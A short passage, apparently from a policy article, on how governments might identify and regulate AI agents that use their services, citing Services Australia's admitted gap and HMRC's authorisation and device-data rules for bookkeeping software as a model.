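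Governments have done less about agents that use their own services. Services Australia admitted in September that it lacked the means to identify such agents. The British tax authority, HMRC, has a usable model in its rules for bookkeeping software. A business owner signs in on HMRC's own site and authorises the software for up to 18 months, without giving it a password. The developer must register with HMRC, and regulations from 2019 require the software to send details of the device and connection with each submission, which help HMRC detect fraud. An AI agent that filed a return through this channel would have to meet the same conditions. HMRC could impose these conditions because it had built an interface for software, and most benefits offices would have to build one before they could do the same.
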